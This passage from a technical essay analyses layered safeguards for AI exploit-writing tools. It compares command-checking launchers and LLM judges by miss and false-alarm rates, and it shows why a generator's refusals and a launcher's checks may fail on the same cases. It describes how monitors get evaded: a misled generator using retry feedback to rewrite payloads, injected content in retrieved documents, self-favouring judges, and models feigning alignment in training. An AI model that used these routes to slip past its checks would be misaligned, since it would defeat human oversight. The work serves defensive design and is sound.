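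Liu and colleagues took 92 of CARE's 139 rules from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 31 from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. They wrote the other 16 themselves. The rules include 32 for download-and-execute and 19 for destructive commands, but there is no separate category for reverse shells.

AgentTrust has 170 rules, with wide coverage of cloud accounts, containers and databases. Yang compared them with a list of 50 patterns for well-known dangerous operations. The short list raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions in the set of 300 and 85.2% in the set of 630. AgentTrust's rules missed 5.4% and 6.4%, with false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 2.1%.

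Those miss rates understate how much the rules miss, because Yang developed the rules alongside the set of 300 and added more when the set of 630 exposed gaps. An early version with 22 rules classified only 44.3% of the 300 actions correctly and a version with 68 rules reached 94.0%, so rules can be written to fit a given test. On 189 unfamiliar actions, the full rule set missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones.

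### From evidence to a decision

CARE gathers four kinds of evidence about a command and scores each from 0 to 1:

- **Type** depends on what the program does. Reading a file scores 0, fetching something over the network scores 0.40, and wiping a disk scores 1. Risky options add to the score, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Path** depends on where the command acts. Writing to a system folder scores 0.70, but reading from the same folder scores only 0.10.
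- **Pattern** comes from the 139 rules. Each rule has a confidence value, which CARE multiplies by a weight for the rule's source (1.00 for MITRE, 0.85 for GTFOBins, 0.60 for the researchers' own). The highest result counts.
- **Structure** depends on the command's shape, for example whether it passes text straight to a program that will execute it.

CARE then adds them up:

$$\text{score} = 0.3\,s_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{path}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{pattern}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{structure}}$$

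A command that scores below 0.15 runs, and CARE blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Anything in between is doubtful.

This example uses the same two thresholds but invented weights of 0.5 for type, 0.2 for path, 0.2 for pattern and 0.1 for structure. One command downloads a file and saves it in the working folder. Its evidence scores are 0.4, 0, 0.5 and 0, so its total is 0.20 + 0 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.30, which counts as doubtful. Another command downloads code and runs it immediately. Its scores are 0.8, 0, 0.9 and 1, so its total is 0.40 + 0 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.68, and the launcher blocks it.

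Under CARE's actual weights, no single kind of evidence can reach the blocking threshold, because even the maximum score of 1 adds at most 0.30 to the total. The total mostly measures how many signs of danger appear together. This limits false alarms, but it can rank a harmless command above a dangerous one. In two of Liu and colleagues' worked examples, a harmless command that copied build files to another machine scored 0.345, while a command that set up attacker code to run later scored 0.18.

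CARE blocks a doubtful command immediately if it strongly matches a catalogue rule, scores high within a dangerous type, writes to a protected location, or touches a file that holds secrets. Otherwise, CARE sends the command and the evidence to an LLM judge, which is instructed to answer "dangerous" when uncertain. In the two examples, the judge allowed the copy and blocked the delayed code.

In AgentTrust, as in Codex, the most severe matching rule decides the verdict, rather than the combined evidence from several rules. A single match with a severe rule is enough to block an action, so one badly written rule can block harmless work. This is probably still the better design for the three payload classes, because a builder who has decided that no exploit should contain a reverse shell wants that rule to apply whatever else the command contains.

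The last step is logging. CARE records the normalised command, the parse tree, the four scores and the decision, and AgentTrust lists the rules that matched. An exploit-writing tool must also log blocked runs separately from failed exploits.

### The test on 549 commands

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of commands that simulate attacks, and the RedCode benchmark. The harmless ones were mainly everyday commands from a public collection. They tuned CARE on a separate set of 1,313 commands and put all variants of a template in the same set, so that near-copies could not appear in both.

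The table compares CARE with some of the alternatives tested. The simplest is a filter of 22 regular expressions (regexes), which are text patterns written in a standard notation. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Method | Dangerous commands caught | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22-rule regex filter | 17.27% | 0.00% | 29.46 |
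| OpenClaw4Layer, a larger set of fixed rules | 57.27% | 0.30% | 72.62 |
| LLM judge on every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09 |
| Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58 |
| CARE, rules only | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99 |
| CARE with its LLM judge | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64 |

The regex filter caught 38 of the 220 dangerous commands. CARE caught 167 and missed 53, a miss rate of about 24%.

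The judge added little. It reviewed 23 commands, blocked 20 and allowed three harmless ones, which cut the false alarms from six to three. That reduction was not statistically significant. When Liu and colleagues removed the automatic block for sensitive paths, 88 commands went to the judge and detection fell to 70.00%, letting through about 13 more dangerous commands. The rules alone also prevented more harm than the rules and judge together on attack commands written by a model.

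CARE's rules depended less on written patterns, the part that most resembles a blocklist, than on path or type evidence. They caught 60.91% of the dangerous commands without the patterns, 52.73% without the path evidence and 42.27% without the type evidence. Removing a component lowers the total score, so some of these losses may only mean that the thresholds no longer fit. A launcher that has only a list of forbidden patterns lacks the path and type evidence that helped CARE most.

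Unrecognised commands probably account for many of the misses. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for doubtful cases from 0.15 to 0.10, CARE's rules caught 96.82% of dangerous commands but flagged 23.10% of harmless ones, an increase of 46 dangerous commands and 70 harmless ones. A program missing from CARE's vocabulary of about 250 gets a type score of 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total and puts the command between the two thresholds. A plain network download scores 0.12, so it falls there too. At its default setting, CARE therefore allows an unfamiliar program to run unless something else about the command looks suspicious, much as AgentTrust allows whatever matches no rule.

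The 75.91% may also be somewhat high because CARE's rules and the test commands may overlap. Of the 220 dangerous commands, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, which labels them by MITRE technique, and two-thirds of CARE's rules come from MITRE. Liu and colleagues say they reduced the overlap between sources but could not rule it out.

The test provides little evidence about the three payload classes. CARE caught 23 of 26 destructive commands and four of five download-and-execute commands, but five commands are far too few to estimate a rate. The test has no separate count for reverse shells.

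### On exploit code, the simple filter did better

Liu and colleagues also tested the 22-rule regex filter and CARE on 123 shell snippets from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, and 123 harmless commands. The regex filter did better, with an F1 of 81.52 against CARE's 66.33. These scores and the false-alarm rates imply that the regex filter caught 86 of the 123 exploit snippets and flagged two harmless commands, while CARE caught 66 and flagged ten.

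The researchers' explanation is that published exploits tend to contain the same few destructive phrases, which a keyword filter catches regardless of context. CARE takes context into account. In one of their examples, a command deletes a file in the temporary folder, which CARE treats as safe, so the deletion gets a path score of 0. CARE also had no rules drawn from individual CVEs.

The regex filter may have caught some exploits only because they delete temporary files, which is often cleanup that a defender's harmless proof might well do too. The test counts every exploit as dangerous, but a launcher built to run exploits has to separate those with harmful payloads from those that print a harmless marker. So neither filter's miss rate here (30% for the regexes, 46% for CARE) applies directly to the three payload classes. The result does show that the ranking of two filters can change with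 the code, so a builder should test the launcher on the generator's own output before choosing between them.

### Most alarms would be false

The main test had two dangerous commands for every three harmless ones. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in real use, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 commands, 100 are dangerous, and at CARE's measured rates it catches 76 of them and misses 24. The other 99,900 are harmless, and a false-alarm rate of 0.91% produces 909 false alarms. Only 76 of the 985 alarms are correct, or about 8%. In general,

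$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of commands that are dangerous, $d$ is the share of dangerous commands that the launcher catches, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. If one command in 100 is dangerous, which is the illustration Liu and colleagues use, the answer rises to 46%.

When dangerous commands are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, about 4% of alarms from CARE's rules without the judge would be correct. Adding the judge would roughly double that share, but this estimate rests on a drop from six false alarms to three. The regex filter raised no false alarms on 329 harmless commands, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

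The real figure for an exploit-writing tool could be much worse. CARE raised false alarms on 8.13% of the harmless commands in the Exploit-DB test. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct at that false-alarm rate and the same test's detection rate. Liu and colleagues drew from a pool in which they had deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous, so this estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary programming. But exploit writing produces many such commands.

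How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Even at CARE's better rate, a person who reviews every alarm will see about twelve false ones for each real one, and may well stop reading them carefully. Sending the command back to the generator for another attempt takes less effort. In a test of 300 ordinary tasks with up to five turns each, CARE blocked four commands, and the agent completed 65.33% of the tasks, the same as with no guard. However, automatic retries also give a misled generator more chances to produce a dangerous command that the guard misses, and a test of harmless tasks cannot measure that risk.

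### Same text, different purpose

No number of rules would prevent every mistake. Yang's second *AgentTrust* paper (June 2026) divides dangerous actions into those with a fixed signature and those that depend on intent. For example, an engineer repairing a failing service may read a stored password with the same command a thief would use, so a rule that blocks the thief also blocks the engineer.

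To test whether more rules would help, Yang added a set covering cloud services, container management and automated build systems to AgentTrust's existing 170 rules. Yang wrote the new rules using development data, then tested them on the 189 unfamiliar actions. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%. The gains came in categories where dangerous actions have recognisable text, with accuracy rising from 40% to 70% on cloud credentials and from 52% to 65% on outgoing network traffic. Accuracy did not change in the three categories that depend most on intent, which were databases (29%), software packages (50%) and monitoring (59%).

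The experiment is fairly thin. Its 189 actions cover eight categories, or about 24 each, and one person wrote all the new rules. The logical argument is stronger. A check that reads only the command must give identical commands the same verdict, but this applies just as much to an LLM judge as to rules. Telling the engineer from the thief requires information from outside the command, such as who asked for the password and where it will go next. Rules can use some information of this kind too, as CARE already does when it scores the same operation differently in a temporary folder and a system folder.

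The problem is less serious for two of the payload classes than for agents in general. Yang counts reverse shells among the threats with a fixed signature. They have legitimate uses, but an exploit-writing tool doesn't need them, because a harmless marker proves the same flaw. The launcher can therefore block them all without having to tell which are legitimate. It can also block all download-and-execute payloads, so it doesn't matter what the remote server would have sent.

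Destructive commands are harder because a test like the one for the lunary flaw has to delete something. An exception for that deletion would also let through the same request sent to a live system, where it would delete a customer's data. To distinguish the two, the launcher needs information about whether the target is a disposable copy.

### One command or a whole script

CARE and AgentTrust achieved their detection rates by judging one command or action at a time. That suits a tool like PenTest2.0, whose model proposes one command per turn. But CVE-Genie's generator writes a Python script, and the command that starts it may contain little more than a filename, so checking that command reveals almost nothing about what the script does. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, Claude Code's permission rules have a similar limit, because blocking patterns in command text guards against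 accidents but does not control what a program does once it is running.

The launcher therefore has to read the script itself. A hook can do this by scanning files before the agent writes them, but matching raw text is even less reliable here. A script in a general-purpose language can assemble a command while it runs, so the dangerous text may not appear anywhere in the file. CARE's parser handles only shell commands, so checking Python exploits would require a different parser, a list of dangerous Python functions, and new tests. The launcher must also run exactly the file it checked, because another process could alter the file in between. Liu and colleagues leave protection against such changes to other parts of the system.

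An agent can also spread harm over several commands that each look ordinary, such as downloading a file, making it executable, and then running it. Liu and colleagues put such sequences outside CARE's scope. AgentTrust checks each session's history for seven dangerous sequences, including one that ends in a reverse shell and one that ends in mass deletion. When Yang switched this feature off, neither accuracy nor the miss rate changed. However, both test sets cleared the history after every action, so no sequence could form and the feature's value is still unknown.

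A launcher that reads a whole script can more easily spot a sequence such as a download followed by execution, because both steps appear in the same file. But it also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks the script line by line, and each harmless line independently has a 0.91% chance of triggering an alarm, then a harmless 50-line script has a $1 - 0.9909^{50}$, or about 37%, chance of triggering at least one. Lines in a real script are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different, and a builder can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on single commands will hold for whole scripts.

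## What would make the two layers fail independently?

A launcher that misses a quarter of dangerous scripts may be good enough if the generator rarely writes them. The combined protection also depends on whether the launcher tends to miss the same scripts that the generator fails to refuse. If a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, the joint miss rate (the share of dangerous cases that both layers let through) is the product of the two miss rates, $p_1 p_2$. Under this assumption, if the generator writes the forbidden payload in, for illustration, 20% of dangerous cases and the launcher misses 25% of dangerous scripts, the joint miss rate is 5%.

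If the misses are correlated, the exact formula has a second term:

$$\text{joint miss rate} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,s_1 s_2$$

Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each miss recorded as 1 and each catch as 0. It is positive when the layers tend to miss the same cases. Each $s$ is the standard deviation of one layer's misses, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.4 for the generator and 0.433 for the launcher. With $\rho = 0.3$, the second term is $0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.433$, or about 0.052. The joint miss rate is then about 10.2%, roughly double the product of the two layers' miss rates.

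Out of 1,000 dangerous cases, the generator lets 200 through. If the two layers failed independently, the launcher would miss 50 of those, but here it misses about 102. Its miss rate on the scripts that reach it is therefore 51%, compared with 25% for dangerous scripts in general. A builder who tested the launcher on a public collection of attack code would not see this higher rate.

When the two miss rates differ, $\rho$ cannot reach 1. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives its maximum as $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_2)/(p_2(1-p_1))}$, where $p_1$ is the smaller miss rate. In this example the maximum is 0.87, which occurs when the launcher misses everything the generator misses.

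| Correlation | Both layers miss | Launcher's miss rate on scripts that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 10.2% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 13.7% | 68% |
| 0.87 (maximum) | 20.0% | 100% |

False alarms combine differently from misses, because either layer alone can stop harmless work. If the generator wrongly refuses 4% of harmless requests and the launcher independently stops 2% of harmless scripts, the combined false-alarm rate is $1 - 0.96 \times 0.98$, or 5.9%. This is roughly the sum of the two rates, whereas the combined miss rate is the product of the layers' miss rates. Correlation between the layers reduces false alarms. If the launcher blocked only work that the generator had already refused, the total would stay at 4%.

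In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) illustrate both effects with invented detection rates. Three layers that stop 60%, 70% and 50% of direct attacks together let 6% through, while the two filters among them wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. But when the attack is in a retrieved document, the filter on the user's input reduces the share of attacks that get through only from 80% to 76%, because it doesn't check the document. Multiplying miss rates makes sense only if each layer checks the content that contains the attack.

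### Why separately built programs fail together

Engineers once hoped to get independent failures by keeping developers apart. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification without talking to one another, and a voting program selects the majority answer. Some proponents argued that each version could then be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

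Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases, counting a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

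Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. The reported test statistic implies that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong with limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the result either, since every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities in the experiment.

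Coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five agent systems, in three programming languages. They recorded 429 coincident failures, against about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

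These experiments all compare programs that do the same job. A generator and a launcher do different jobs, so the size of the correlation doesn't apply to them, though the explanation for it might.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

The standard explanation comes from a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review in detail. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on case $x$. Two separately written programs both fail on that case with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all cases gives

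$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product rule. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. When difficulty varies, one program's failure is evidence that the case is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. In a toy example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of cases on average. Under the product rule, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of cases, but the true figure is 0.37%, over 100 times higher.

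The same thing can happen to a generator and a launcher that share no parts at all. Suppose that 80% of dangerous cases involve familiar payloads and 20% involve unfamiliar ones, and that within each group the layers fail independently:

| Payload | Share of cases | Generator misses | Launcher misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Unfamiliar | 20% | 60% | 77% | 46.2% |
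| All | 100% | 20% | 25% | 10.2% |

The overall miss rates are again 20% and 25%, and the joint miss rate is again 10.2%. Differences in difficulty are enough to produce a correlation of 0.3.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the extra term becomes a covariance:

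$$\text{joint failure rate} = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, the covariance between the two layers' miss rates can be negative, which makes the joint miss rate lower than it would be if the layers failed independently. For example, if the launcher missed 30% of familiar payloads but only 5% of unfamiliar ones, it would still miss 25% overall, but the joint miss rate would fall to 3%. The aim is therefore to make each layer strong where the other is weak.

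The two layers may fail independently if they rely on different information. Air and colleagues found that refusals depended on how the prompt described the purpose of the work, and a launcher like CARE never receives that description. If a model writes a reverse shell because the request sounded legitimate, the code can still match one of the launcher's rules. But a system prompt full of recognisable command patterns, like SkillShield's, may lead the model to refuse mostly the obvious payloads. The launcher would then receive the less obvious ones, which its own patterns are also more likely to miss.

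### Common causes and the beta factor

Shared difficulty can make two layers fail together even when nothing has gone wrong with either. A common cause, by contrast, is a single fault or circumstance that makes both fail. Reliability engineers often summarise the effect of common causes with the beta factor, the probability that when one channel of a system fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 from work on hardware. He also repeats a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but on only about 0.5% with realistic common causes.

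Suppose the generator misses 200 of every 1,000 dangerous cases, and one in ten of those misses has a cause that also defeats the launcher. Those 20 cases get past both layers. If the launcher also misses a quarter of the other 180, another 45 get through, for a total of 65. Better patterns can reduce the 45 but not the 20 with a shared cause.

This is also why a single beta factor can mislead. Littlewood points out that common faults may differ in kind from ordinary ones. If so, work on each channel would remove mainly the ordinary faults, and the beta factor would rise as the channels improve. He found little hard evidence for or against this.

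### Five common causes and how to remove them

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that AI-based roles in software security can share: training data, model lineage, vendor and training procedure, tools and context, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Several of these apply directly to tools that write and run exploits.

The first common cause to look for is a single list of forbidden payloads. If a builder turns one list into both instructions for the model and patterns for the launcher, a payload missing from the list is missing from both. The model's training may still lead it to refuse, which is an advantage of having a safeguard that the builder didn't write. PenTest2.0 shows signs of this problem because its prompt and blacklist overlap.

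The remedy is to have different people write the two sets of rules from different sources. One person might work from a statement of what harm a test may do, and another from a catalogue of attack techniques. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which the same person wrote specifications in three languages, and comment that "independence was syntactic only". Someone still has to decide what counts as harm, and an error in that decision will affect both layers.

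Separate lists take more work to maintain, and each produces its own false alarms. Keeping people apart can also cause mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

The two layers can also fail together if the launcher uses an LLM to judge doubtful code and that LLM is the model that wrote it. A model that did not refuse to write a script will probably approve running it. Ghanem cites work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models recognise their own output and score it more favourably than human annotators do. Darapaneni and colleagues also warn that layers from one model family fail together.

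No judge should be able to overrule a block that the launcher's fixed rules impose on the three payload classes. Any judge for the remaining cases should come from a different provider. This adds delay and expense, and a second company will see exploit code for flaws that may not have a patch yet. A different provider is also fairly weak evidence of independence, because providers train on much of the same public code. In one comparison that Ghanem cites, nine models from several providers made broadly the same coding errors. Even a launcher with no model in it can share the generator's blind spots if the developer asks the generator's model to draft the blocking patterns.

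The third is a launcher that relies on the generator's description of its own code. If the generator wrongly labels a script as a harmless version check, the launcher repeats the mistake. A generator misled by planted instructions may supply whatever label those instructions specify. A real launcher can't count on labels as accurate as those in Yang's test set, where people wrote the descriptions and 126 of the 560 for dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the threat. Yang hid the descriptions from the LLM judges for that reason.

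The launcher should therefore check the code it is about to run, along with facts it has collected itself, such as the target's address and whether the target is a disposable copy. The same principle applies to human reviewers. PenTest2.0 shows the model's reason next to each command, whereas Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. The drawback is that the launcher loses information about purpose. For example, it would block the harmless deletion in the lunary test unless the operator had registered it as an exception before the run.

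The two layers can also fail together if one configuration file or account controls both. A bad edit to a shared settings file, or an intruder who takes over an administrator's account, can remove both the system prompt and the blocking rules. An agent with write access to the file might do the same by accident.

To prevent this, the builder can keep the two sets of rules in separate files under separate accounts, give the generator no write access to either, and configure the launcher not to start without its rules. Turning off either layer should require a second person's approval. Ghanem lists disabling a control among the decisions that people should always make. These precautions slow down legitimate changes, and a small team may not have a second person available. They also don't stop a harmful user who owns the machine from switching off the launcher, which would make the joint miss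 rate equal to the generator's.

The fifth is a retry loop that feeds the launcher's objections back to the generator. A generator that included a dangerous payload by mistake can use the objection to remove it. A misled generator may instead rewrite the payload, and then every objection helps it find a form that the launcher misses. Retries increase the risk even without this feedback. If the launcher has an independent 25% chance of missing each version, the chance that at least one gets through within five attempts is $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%.

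A launcher that finds one of the three payload classes should therefore end the run and call a person. It can still allow retries for minor problems, such as a command it could not parse. This policy will end some runs that a simple correction would have saved. Such cases should be rare in ordinary programming, where CARE blocked very few commands, but more common in exploit writing.

### Different mechanisms can still fail together

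A language model and a list of text patterns can miss the same exploits even though they work very differently. Ghanem argues that fixed tools don't share a model's assumptions, so they provide real independence for the kinds of fault they cover, and that their weakness is coverage. But gaps in coverage also count towards the joint miss rate. If the rules cover only well-known payloads, and the model is also worse at recognising unfamiliar ones, the two layers' misses will coincide.

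Safety engineers face the same problem even with much more dissimilar parts. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* considers a protection system with one channel that contains software and another that contains only hardware. It derives a conservative upper limit on the system's failure rate from information about how difficulty varies for the hardware, rather than simply multiplying the two channels' failure rates.

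Yang found no detectable correlation between a rule layer and LLM judges, but the data were also compatible with a meaningful association, so Yang did not conclude that the two were independent.

### The case for comparing failures before adding layers

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a related argument about alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. They start with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

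Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge all three to be vulnerable to the same five conditions. They conclude that developers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions, even if it fails more often.

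In the running example, the correlation formula gives a joint miss rate of 10.2% for a launcher that misses 25% of dangerous scripts and whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the generator's. The joint rate is only 8% for a launcher that misses 40% but fails independently of the generator. A builder who compared launchers only by their individual miss rates would therefore choose the wrong one.

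Dung and Mai call their assessment exploratory, and they reached it by argument, without measuring joint failures. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasions. The seven techniques all concern how developers train or modify an AI system, so the findings provide little evidence about a separate launcher. But a builder could draw up the same kind of table for a generator and launcher before deciding which safeguard to add.

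Ghanem wants to replace such judgements with measurement. The central point is that independence is a property of a pair. The same launcher might be independent of one generator and strongly correlated with another, so neither a separate test of each layer nor the fact that different companies built them can settle the matter. For this pair, Ghanem's measure would be

$$R = \frac{\text{launcher's miss rate on the generator's own dangerous scripts}}{\text{launcher's miss rate on dangerous scripts from other sources}}$$

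The layers fail independently when $R$ is 1 and tend to fail together when it is higher. In the running example, $R$ is 51% divided by 25%, or about 2.

A builder could estimate this by passing both collections through the launcher's check and counting the misses, without running any of the scripts. Ghanem recommends reporting the result separately for each kind of fault and repeating the measurement whenever either role gets a new model. The main practical difficulty is getting enough scripts. A generator that refuses reliably will produce few dangerous ones to test, and with 20 scripts in each collection, a difference of ten misses to five could easily be due to chance. Ghanem reports no such experiment and hypothesizes that roles built on the same models fail together, though the coding-agent studies suggest that they do.

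### Correlated layers still help

A second layer is useful whenever it catches anything the first one missed. At a correlation of 0.3, the launcher cuts the miss rate from 20% to 10.2%, and it still stops some dangerous scripts at any correlation below the maximum of 0.87. As long as adding the launcher doesn't weaken the generator, the joint miss rate can't be higher than the generator's own.

The N-version experiments also support this reply. Knight and Leveson said that their result did not make the method useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the original 27 programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some individual programs. For programs written by coding agents, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote among three.

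Even a layer that misses most dangerous actions can catch some that another layer misses. Yang added a blocklist of 50 patterns to each of four sets of three LLM judges. The list missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself. Across the four sets, it made nine catches that the judges had missed, or two if referring an action to a person counts as stopping it.

So a builder has good reason to keep correlated layers, but not to rely on the product of their miss rates. The error matters most when the builder uses the 5% estimate to justify relaxing the model's refusals or running exploits without a sandbox. Even a correctly measured joint miss rate does not apply to an adaptive attacker, who will look for the cases that both layers miss. Yang warns that a low correlation on a fixed set of tests offers no protection against such an attack.

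## Do stacked safeguards fail independently when measured?

No published study appears to count how often a generator writes a forbidden payload and the launcher then lets it run. In related work, researchers have compared the misses of fixed rules with those of LLM judges, attacked stacks of safeguards around a chat model, and passed a model's own attack commands through a launcher. The rules and the judges failed almost independently, but most of the test cases came from collections that had shaped the rules.

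### A judge and a set of rules, or two judges

Yang assembled 1,119 proposed agent actions, each labelled with the correct response. A guard should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180, so misses can occur only among the 560. The rule layer came from AgentTrust and had grown to 174 text patterns. The four LLM judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer could return allow, warn, block or review, where "review" sends the action to a person. A review counts as a catch in the figures below unless noted otherwise.

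The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%) and the Opus judge missed 59 (10.5%). If the two failed independently, they would both miss about eight actions (1.4%). They both missed seven (1.3%). The Haiku judge also missed 59 actions, so Haiku and Opus would both miss about six (1.1%) if they failed independently. They both missed 29 (5.2%), almost half of each judge's misses.

To compare stacks of different sizes and qualities, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all equally good, that would produce the same joint miss rate:

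$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. For the rules and Opus, $g = \sqrt{0.134 \times 0.105} = 0.119$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119} = \frac{-4.38}{-2.13} = 2.06$$

For Haiku and Opus, $g$ is simply 0.105, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.105} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} = 1.32$$

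The rules and Opus were therefore equivalent to about two independent layers, while the second judge added about a third of a layer. The first estimate's excess over 2 means little, because seven joint misses are compatible with anything from 1.72 to 2.48 layers. The other pairs followed the same pattern, with a judge and the rules equivalent to between 1.80 and 2.13 layers, and two judges to between 1.21 and 1.57.

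When two layers have different miss rates, the measure is above 1 even if they overlap completely (for the rules and Opus it would be 1.06). It also doesn't reflect how much dangerous code the layers stop. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of dangerous code score a perfect 2 but together let 81% of it through.

Judges from different companies also missed some of the same cases. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections. Pairing it with each of the other four judges was worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

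Language models share errors on ordinary questions as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong on the HELM leaderboard, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, choosing randomly among the wrong answers would produce 33% agreement. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more. Models also share errors when they check code. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three judges (two Qwen models and one Gemma model) unanimously accepted 16.4% of incorrect programs, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

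Choosing models for their differences helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks. They measured how differently the models structure their answers to unrelated chat prompts, then used that measure to pick groups of five. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. A builder who uses an LLM judge from a different provider than the generator should expect a similarly modest gain, but combining a model with the rules is more promising than combining it with another model.

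These results apply to the generator and launcher only by inference, because an LLM judge works differently from a generator that can refuse. A judge must give a verdict on one finished action, whereas a generator decides whether to comply based on a request, a stated purpose and the rest of the conversation. A generator can also comply in part, by writing the exploit with a harmless marker. The judges in Yang's test checked actions that came from elsewhere, but a launcher checks only code that its own generator did not refuse to write. The results make it reasonable to hope that text patterns and a model's refusals miss different cases, but they don't give the correlation for any particular pair.

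### Does sending an action to a person count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other judges did so on 2 to 17, and the rules on 3. These count as catches if a person reviews every such action and decides correctly. If nobody reviews them, the launcher stops them only if it holds each action until someone answers. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study reports every result under both assumptions.

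| Layers combined | Joint misses, review counted as a catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses, review counted as a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

The choice changed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of GPT-5.5 when reviews counted as catches:

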